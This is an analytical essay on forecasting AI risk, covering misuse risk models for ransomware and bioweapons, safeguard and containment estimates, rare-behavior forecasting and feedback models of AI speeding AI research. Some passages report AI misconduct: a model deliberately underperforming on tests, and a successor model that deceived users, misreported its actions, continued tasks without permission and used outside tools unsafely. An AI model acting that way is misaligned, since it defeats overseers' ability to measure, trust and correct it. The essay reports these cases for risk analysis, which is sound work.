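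Saeri and colleagues handled conflicts of interest in a fairly typical way. Their funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but had no influence on the analysis, and the core team declared no competing interests. Some panellists may have had interests in AI companies or policy, and the researchers relied on anonymity and the size of the panel to limit the effect. This works with 272 people, but a panel of five is too small for it, so each person's interests need separate attention.

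Secrecy is harder to deal with. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed worried that AI would speed up progress in secret, leaving outsiders unable to see it or respond. A panel that works only from public evidence will miss that progress. But a company can't send details of a new attack method to 20 consultants, and it won't want its rivals to learn how good its next model is.

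A panel rarely needs the dangerous details. To estimate the damage from a leak, it needs to know that the model broke into 13 of 20 networks and how long each attempt took, but not the methods it used. When a panel does need those details, the company can bring in a few outsiders under confidentiality agreements, as Anthropic did when METR spent eleven weeks there, and decide with them what to publish.

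The company could also run two panels on the same question, one with the confidential evidence and one without, and publish both results. If the informed panel says 12% and the uninformed one says 3%, the government learns, without seeing the confidential evidence, that the public evidence is seriously misleading.

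## Estimating how likely a capable model is to cause harm

A company that expects its next model to break into 13 of 20 secret networks still doesn't know how likely the model is to hurt anyone. That depends on how many criminals get hold of the model, how often they attack, how well real businesses defend themselves, and what a successful attack costs. A risk model links these quantities in a chain that runs from a model's ability to a harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. For deliberate misuse, the usual form is

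expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure for filling in this equation. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers argue that companies' capability thresholds measure the source of the danger but not the danger itself, so nobody can tell how much risk a safeguard removes.

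### A ransomware gang with and without the model

The first step is to choose attack scenarios. The method paper classifies attacks by attacker, target and method, which allows 560 combinations. The team kept nine, favoring attacks that already happen often and in which AI should make a noticeable difference. The nine range from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In the scenario the team documented most fully, gangs of about ten people extort ransoms from companies with 75 to 250 employees.

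Next, the modeler breaks the attack into steps and keeps only those where failure would end the attack. The attack's chance of success is then the product of the chances of success at each step. If the attacker can try several independent routes and needs only one to work, the chance is 1 minus the product of each route's chance of failure. Two such routes that work 30% and 20% of the time give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

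The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminal groups that rent their software from specialist suppliers. They estimated that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, 80 of those attacked companies of the size in the scenario, 32 of those used the same form of extortion, and about 10 of those got in by the same route. Because most of these fractions are rough, they gave a range of 1 to 40 gangs. They estimated that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. That figure lies between the 150 attacks they thought a ten-person team could manage and the 350 that historical data implied.

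An outside specialist reviewed each baseline. To test whether these reviews catch mistakes, the team once falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

The table completes the calculation. The baseline numbers of gangs and attempts are the study's, and the other figures are invented.

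| | Without the model | With the model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of success | 3% | 7.2% | 2.4 times |
| Damage per success | $300,000 | $400,000 | 1.3 times |
| Expected damage per year | $18 million | $130 million | 7.2 times |

The 3% comes from multiplying the chances of success at four steps, which are 50%, 40%, 50% and 30%. The model raises each by only ten percentage points, but this more than doubles the chance of completing all four. Since the other quantities rise too, a model that helps a little everywhere can do more damage than one that greatly improves the chance of success at a single step.

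The fourth and fifth steps connect these quantities to test scores. The team sorted the tasks in two hacking benchmarks by difficulty. For each of about five tasks, it asked experts to suppose that this was the hardest task a model could reliably complete, and to estimate quantities such as the number of gangs and the chance of success at each step. Once the experts have answered, a company can forecast the score of a model it hasn't built yet and look up the corresponding risk. But answering the questions is a lot of work. The ransomware scenario needed 50 estimates from each person in each round, and only nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part.

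Finally, a computer combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Multiplying the best guesses would be simpler but would usually give too low an answer, because the ranges stretch much further upward than downward. The study uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

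If the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the mean would be 13.5, higher than the best guess of 10. The same method gives a mean of 229 attempts per gang. The expected number of attacks is then about 3,100 a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses. The simulation also gives the probability that damage will exceed a given sum, which a single average can't.

### Results from nine scenarios

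The study compared three levels of AI: none, the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model able to complete every task in the two benchmarks. The October 2025 models raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and the hypothetical model raised it much further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. None of the four quantities was the main source of the increase in every scenario, and attempts per attacker never contributed the most, partly because more attacks would attract more police attention.

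In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. One possible reason is that weak AI tools hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably came from how the damage was calculated. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and for the other eight the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. Where the baseline range was lopsided, the model often gave a narrower, more symmetrical one. For example, if it kept the most likely number of gangs at 10 but changed the range from 1 to 40 to 5 to 15, the mean would drop from 13.5 to 10, and the risk would appear to fall by a quarter although the best guess hadn't changed.

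The language model was also more conservative than people. In the scenario that both assessed, its probabilities were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The human estimates gave a larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large, so the other eight results may be too low. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions and offer them so that experts can see where they disagree. A company could use this kind of model to find out which estimate its answer depends on most and spend its money on improving it.

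### What a static model leaves out

Each of these risk models describes a single year in which nobody reacts to anyone else. Murray and colleagues chose a static network because data are scarce. In the companion study, they acknowledge leaving out defenders' responses, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, though easier attacks should attract more attackers.

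The two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions. In the ransomware example, if businesses improve their defenses until the chance of success is back to 3%, the expected damage falls from $130 million to $54 million. If defenses stay the same and the higher success rate attracts another 15 gangs, the expected damage doubles from $130 million to about $260 million. A company could calculate the damage under both assumptions and report the range. It should redo the estimate often, because criminals change their methods from year to year.

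Expert estimates also handle rare disasters poorly. Suppose 999 of 1,000 successful attacks cost $200,000 each and the other costs $1 billion, perhaps because it spreads out of control. The average cost is then $1.2 million, and the single disaster accounts for 83% of it. An expert picturing a typical attack will give a figure near $200,000. The method paper recommends modeling such extremes separately.

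The capability scores used to estimate risk may also be wrong. If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario that relies on its score underestimates the risk, and adding more scenarios does not reduce the error. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty, if included, would outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation.

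### Adding containment to the calculation

The nine scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the model. That made sense when safeguards were easy to get around, but it leaves out how containment affects attackers' access. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

The chance that a model open to customers causes harm depends largely on the strength of its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) estimates this chance from the time that misuse takes. Suppose that 100 novices want to cause a certain harm, which would take each of them 1,000 hours without the model, and that two are willing to spend that long. An unprotected model cuts the work to 200 hours, which 20 of them would spend. With safeguards, they must also find a way past the refusals, so the total rises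 to 700 hours, which four would spend. Releasing the model therefore adds 18 capable attackers without safeguards and two with them. The company can pay testers to measure how long it takes to get past the refusals, but it has to guess how long malicious people would persist.

For a model that stays inside the company, the main route to outside misuse is theft. The company can estimate this risk by combining its capability forecast with a risk model. The simulation behind its forecast of 13 networks gave a 32% chance of 15 or more, and implies about a 46% chance of 11 to 14 and a 22% chance of 10 or fewer. Suppose a panel estimates, for each of these three ranges, the chance that thieves with a copy of the model would cause over $1 billion of damage within a year.

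| Networks broken into | Chance of this result | Chance of the damage if the weights leak | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 22% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 11 to 14 | 46% | 3% | 1.4% |
| 15 or more | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8% |

Using only the central forecast of 13 networks would have given 3%. The true figure is higher because the strongest versions of the model are much more dangerous than the middling ones. If the chance of a leak is 5% under ordinary security and 1% in the isolated cluster, the chance of the damage is about 0.24% and 0.05% respectively. For a loss of at least $1 billion, the cluster therefore reduces the expected loss by at least $1.9 million, which the company can compare with the cluster's cost. This estimate is a minimum because it covers only one kind of harm.

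### Forecasting a human-caused epidemic

Records of ransomware attacks can supply a baseline, but large biological attacks have been too rare to do so. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers therefore asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate directly the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then gave new estimates, assuming that language models had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

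Without any such assumption, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters' answers were similar. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3%, and at 1.5% it is about 14%.

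The panel also considered a separate scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies kept their strongest models' weights private and protected those models against attempts to get around refusals, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. A single company can adopt only some of them, because it can't make DNA suppliers screen their orders or stop a rival from publishing a comparable model's weights.

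Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts on its panel expected AI to reach the virology threshold after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The institute established this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, within months of surveying the panel. It thinks models had probably passed another of the thresholds too, for long written answers about biological threats. Of the experts, 78% held doctorates and 59% worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. These are strong credentials, but few of them concern the speed of AI progress. A government that had planned its safeguards around the panel's dates would have been about five years late.

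The estimates of harm are still usable because the researchers asked about the threshold and its consequences separately. If they had asked only for the overall risk in 2028, the answer would have combined the harm estimates with the mistaken dates, and readers could not have separated the two.

The risk may not really be 1.5% now. Experts who expected no AI to pass the test until the 2030s may have imagined that any AI able to pass would also be good at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. Since a model passed so early, passing may be weaker evidence of practical help than they assumed. They may also have raised their estimates partly because a pass by 2026 would mean that AI was advancing quickly in general. The institute could check by asking the same experts for new estimates now that they know the result.

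### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

The most direct evidence of practical help comes from experiments in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it.

An uplift of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 5 means that people did five times as well. Such experiments can take months, by which time the company may have a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to estimate a new model's uplift from earlier experiments with a regression, a formula fitted to past data:

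predicted uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

Each β is how much the uplift changes when that score rises by one point. The company would run a full experiment only as an occasional check, or when the prediction crossed a limit set in advance. Suppose past experiments gave the formula 0.5 + 0.02 × the biology score + 0.01 × the score for following instructions. A new model with scores of 80 and 70 would have a predicted uplift of 2.8. If the limit were 2.5, the company would begin a human experiment before giving anyone outside access. The company could also predict the uplift before training finished by using forecast scores.

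Nobody could fit a reliable formula to the public data, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not fit one. Of the nine public evaluations they list, only one has open data and four don't give a sample size. Reported uplift ranges from 0.94, in a study of 15 teams planning biological attacks, to 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 on a related planning task. Estimates can differ even for the same model on the same task. Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the task used for Opus 4 in the Sonnet system card, but 1.5 in its next study.

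The closest thing to a usable series is Anthropic's test of how well people could reconstruct a virus on paper or by other safe means, in which uplift rose from 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A regression on two benchmarks and a constant has three coefficients, so it would fit those three results perfectly even if the benchmarks were unrelated to uplift. A better start would be to test a dozen or more models on the same task, with refusals switched off and similarly skilled participants given equal time. The researchers would also need each participant's results to estimate how much of the difference between models was due to chance.

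More data wouldn't remove every difficulty. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so it's hard to tell which one matters. A new frontier model will often score higher than any model in the data, and once it gets nearly everything right, its score can barely rise even if its uplift does. The ratio can also mislead, because an improvement from 1% to 5% and one from 18% to 90% are both an uplift of 5, but the second is far more alarming. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. For a risk model, the company should keep both success rates as well as the ratio.

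### Behavior too rare to appear in a test

Some harms come from things a model does very rarely. Suppose a company runs 900 tests and the model never gives dangerous help. If the true rate of dangerous help were p, the chance of 900 clean results in a row would be (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 0.33%, so the tests can't rule out any rate below 0.33% with 95% confidence. At 0.33%, the model would give dangerous help about 300 times in 90,000 uses. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit, so the company would need about 270,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 90,000.

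Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test by measuring how often each request succeeds. A model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses today might succeed once in 1,000 attempts. They use the highest of these rates, called elicitation probabilities, in a small test to predict the highest rate among many more requests. Hydrologists similarly use decades of river records to estimate the largest flood expected in a century.

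The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p).

A higher score means a more dangerous request. Among the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

log(share of requests above the score) = a × score + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n requests, the worst should be roughly the one that only a share of 1 ÷ n exceeds, so its predicted score is

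Q = −(log n + b) ÷ a,

and its elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q)).

Suppose the fit gives a = −5 and b = −16.47. For the 900 requests in the test, the formula gives a worst elicitation probability of about 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. For the customers' 90,000 requests, Q is −1.01 and the probability is 6.4%, so the company should expect one of them to work about once in 16 attempts. A tester who tried each of the 900 requests once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

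To test the method, the researchers generated many requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tried them on two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the worst request were that accurate 72% of the time across all the test sizes they tried, some as small as 100 requests. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

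A factor of ten is a wide margin, allowing anything from 0.64% to 64% in the example. That is still far more informative than a test with no failures, which doesn't show how close the model came to failing. However, the forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest scores and assume that customers' requests resemble the test's. They don't cover an attacker who studies the refusals and adapts. The method also needs a working model, so it can use a small test to forecast behavior in a large release but can't predict how the next model will behave.

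### Why a successor can behave worse

For accidents, the attacker in the equation is the model itself, and its propensity replaces the number of criminals:

expected incidents = tasks × chance that the model tries something harmful × chance that it succeeds × chance that monitoring misses it.

The risk that a model will attempt harm and succeed has no baseline without AI. The chance of success depends mainly on the model's ability, which usually rises from one generation to the next, while the chance of an attempt depends on what training rewarded and can rise or fall.

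OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case. OpenAI cancelled its planned release in September 2026, less than a month after releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

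The case shows that a newer version can behave worse than the one it was meant to replace. OpenAI gave the newspaper no ability scores, so we can't tell whether the newer version was also more capable. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it, which suggests that the company blames the training that came after pretraining. If so, a forecast based on log-perplexity would not have predicted the worse behavior.

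An invented example shows how much this can matter. In each case the model does a million tasks a day.

| | Tries something harmful | Succeeds | Monitoring misses it | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 40% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Successor, better behaved | 1 in 1,000,000 | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Successor, worse behaved | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 20% | 16 |

Both successors are twice as likely as the current model to succeed when they try, but one causes a fifth as many incidents and the other forty times as many. Monitoring is worse in the last row because a model that misreports its actions is harder to catch. The kind of deception that OpenAI found can therefore raise two of the factors at once.

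Until the company can test the successor, it should assume a wide range of possible propensities rather than extrapolate a trend. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that the rate of attempts stays at one in 100,000, a 25% chance that it is ten times higher, and a 25% chance that it is ten times lower. The expected rate is then about three in 100,000, triple the current one, even though the rate is as likely to fall as to rise. Ruling out the highest of these rates would take about 30,000 tests without an attempt in realistic conditions, and the company needs a sandbox strong enough to run them in.

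## Forecasting faster AI progress and other structural effects

A company can estimate the damage that ransomware gangs and a model's attempts at harm might do in a year because it can count them, but some harm involves neither. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents leaves out how a technology changes the conditions in which people make decisions. A structural effect is a change in the wider situation, such as faster AI research or stronger competition, that no single misuse or accident accounts for.

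Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Many people think this helped cause and widen the war, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The railways had worked as intended, and nobody had misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a similar possibility with nuclear weapons. If AI allowed one country to track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might attack first in a crisis for fear of losing them.

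One sign that a risk has a structural cause is that it would have stayed about the same if one person had behaved better. What looks like an accident can have such a cause. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Staff at an AI company might switch off a slow monitoring system for the same reasons.

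### Why tests of one model miss these effects

A company can't measure structural effects by testing one copy of a model, because these effects depend on what people do with the model afterwards, including how many copies they run. Suppose a model finds a useful improvement to the training process once in 2,000 hours of work. One copy tested for a week would probably find none, but 100,000 copies working day and night would find about 1,200 a day, minus any duplicates. In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

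The effects also depend on how rivals respond. A competitor that hears about the model may cut its own safety testing to catch up, and no test of the first company's model would show that. Finally, a model that has little effect on AI progress when it answers customers' questions may have a large one if it is used to design its successor.

This complicates the case for keeping a dangerous model internal. The company can still use the model to develop the next one, and will have more computing power to do so if it isn't serving the model to customers. Containment that prevents outside misuse may therefore not slow AI progress, and could even speed it up.

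### A simple feedback model

The structural effect that matters most to a capability forecast is AI speeding up AI research. Suppose that a company's models double in capability in four months, and that each later doubling is shorter than the one before by a factor f, because better models make better researchers. If f is 1.2, the second doubling takes 4 ÷ 1.2, or 3.3 months, and the third takes 2.8. When f is greater than 1, the number of doublings after t months is

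doublings = −log(1 − t × (1 − 1 ÷ f) ÷ 4) ÷ log f.

If f is exactly 1, there is no acceleration and the number is simply t ÷ 4.

| Months | f = 1 | f = 1.05 | f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 7.6 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 6.9 | no finite limit |

With f at 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, or into seven years with f at 1.05. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so the model must break down before then, but it shows how quickly a forecast can go wrong.

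After six months the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. After a year, a model's time horizon would be only about 12% longer with f at 1.05 than with f at 1, which is a smaller change than METR's March 2026 correction made for some models. Forecasters who waited for clear evidence of acceleration would therefore get it late. Suppose a dangerous ability is six doublings away and the safeguards take 18 months to build. The company would have 24 months with no feedback, which is enough time to finish, but only 16 months with f at 1.2, and most of those would pass before the trend had clearly bent upwards.

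The model also implies that a compulsory wait between generations would limit the speed of progress, because no generation could take less time than the wait, however short the research becomes. If each generation brings one doubling and progress stops during the wait, the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would limit the fastest case to about 9.4 doublings in 24 months. A 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's proposed range, would limit it to about four. In practice, people and older models would keep working during the wait, so the effect would be weaker.

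### What could weaken the feedback

The simple model assumes that f never changes and leaves out everything that might slow research down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback into parts that researchers can try to measure. They express each part as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their basic version,

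total feedback = effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on new discoveries).

If the total exceeds 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the company adds no people or computing power, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless the company keeps adding both.

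Suppose the three effects are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.8. In the simple model, f for algorithms is 2^(total − 1), which is about 0.87, so each doubling of their efficiency takes 15% longer than the one before. If models then become much better at research and the third effect rises from 0.8 to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before.

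The first of these effects is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found it to be well below 1, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, it picks quickly at first and then leaves the higher apples to people. Even full automation of research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because each new design might be harder to find than the last. The statistician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that it would, since a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one.

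Slow experiments are another limit. Suppose that 40% of a research project consists of waiting for training runs, and AI makes the remaining 60% ten times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10) = 2.2.

Making that 60% a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.5 times. A clever enough AI might avoid this limit by choosing better experiments and running fewer of them, which economists would call substituting thinking for computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far this substitution can go, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but their data end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the research.

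The supply of computing power could also hold progress back. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert on the institute's standing panel expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. That is 2.6 times the 2024 figure, or growth of about 17% a year. Companies also get more computing from each gigawatt as chips improve, but if capability doubled every two months, it would grow far faster than companies could build data centres.

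The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that models could become much better at optimising training code without improving as fast at other work. If so, a company whose research sped up would be wrong to shorten its forecast of the time until models pose a biological weapons risk by the same factor. Doing so for hacking might be less wrong, because hacking draws on skills similar to those used to optimise code.

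Even with these limits, it isn't safe to judge the feedback by the speed of progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations. Research can pass that point before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be very fast without passing it, for example because investors have paid for more computers.

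### Timing developers with and without AI

Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the least certain part of the feedback is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. No published experiment has measured this directly at a frontier company, and the closest experimental evidence concerns programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on the open-source projects involved for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Because they had chosen the tasks before the toss, AI couldn't improve the result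 just by producing more code or splitting one task into several. The researchers also asked machine-learning specialists and economists to forecast the outcome, and paid them up to $50 for accuracy.

| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
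| Measured result | +19% |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the economists had expected it to take 61. Even after finishing the work, the developers thought AI had made them faster. Their misjudgment is the trial's most important lesson for forecasters, because most figures for how much AI speeds up research come from asking researchers.

The slowdown applies to a particular setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew the projects very well, but fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. The developers worked mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the frontier. With only 16 developers, the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer.

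METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the 47 new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time AI saves, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

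This bias can be large. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 with it, and three that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time from 74 hours to 19.3, a saving of 74%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR then ran a survey, which has the opposite bias. From February to April 2026 it asked 349 technical workers about the speed and the value of their work, since AI can speed up work that has little value. METR (2026) gives the example of a dashboard that a researcher might now build very quickly but that matters little to the project. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On the question that METR repeated for other years, respondents put their gain at 1.3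 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

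A newer design compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In a pilot that METR described on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, according to its list of research notes (*研究笔记*). This design measures how much more a newer model helps than an older one. For forecasting, that is more useful than a comparison with no AI, because the feedback depends on the gain from one generation to the next.

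### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether AI progress had become self-sustaining. They found that each extra point of capability on Epoch AI's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to sustain itself. They estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on the gains that AI engineers reported. So the feedback was too weak, but they saw evidence that it was growing.

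The 9% depends heavily on whose reports one uses. In METR's survey, the claimed gain in value rose from 1.3 times to 2 times in a year. At its recent pace, the index would have risen by about 15 points in that time, so the claimed gain grew by about 3% per point ((2 ÷ 1.3)^(1 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.03), a fifth of what self-sustaining acceleration would require. The survey included many academics and founders, who may gain less from AI than staff at frontier companies. Still, a threefold difference between two reasonable inputs is a good reason to treat the calculation as a first draft, as METR does in its note. METR also notes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible.

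Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He interprets OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and he expects each increase in capability to produce a smaller speed-up than the last. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from costs, finding that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had become more expensive.

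In September Naam could also say that there was no sign of faster progress. That claim has become hard to defend since METR estimated, as described earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes. On the simplest reading, AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 1.9 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.6.

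Anthropic had drawn a more cautious conclusion from its own measurements. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. These findings are compatible, because research would be only about a third faster if AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, so the 26% figure needs an outside check.

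Two months later Anthropic was less sure. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which is the doubling rule described earlier. Whether METR's estimate already satisfies that rule depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI, which METR could only guess.

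Critics of METR's finding objected that the public report left out evidence, and pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its capabilities. Hyperdimensional attributes these objections to David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Both spoke in a personal capacity, as does Hyperdimensional's author, who also works for OpenAI. The point about spending doesn't contradict METR, which had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. A company can also spend money on experiments and on running more copies of its model, and either would speed up research. If such spending explains Anthropic's acceleration, progress could slow again when the money runs short.

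Code output exaggerates how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to METR's summary of a July note by its researcher Thomas Kwa, this implies that each researcher is more than twice as productive, on standard economic assumptions. That gain is large but far below eightfold, and doubling each researcher's productivity doesn't necessarily double the company's rate of progress.

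Companies could settle more of this by publishing a few figures. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how quickly algorithms are improving inside the companies, how the companies divide their research budgets among people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Even with those figures, one speed-up wouldn't prove that f exceeds 1, because research could become twice as fast when agents arrive and then stay at that speed. To detect feedback, forecasters need to see the pace rise again with the next generation of models, after allowing for any growth in staff and computing power.

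### Forecasts of a sudden acceleration

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in 2025 to find out which evidence would change people's minds about whether AI progress will speed up. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

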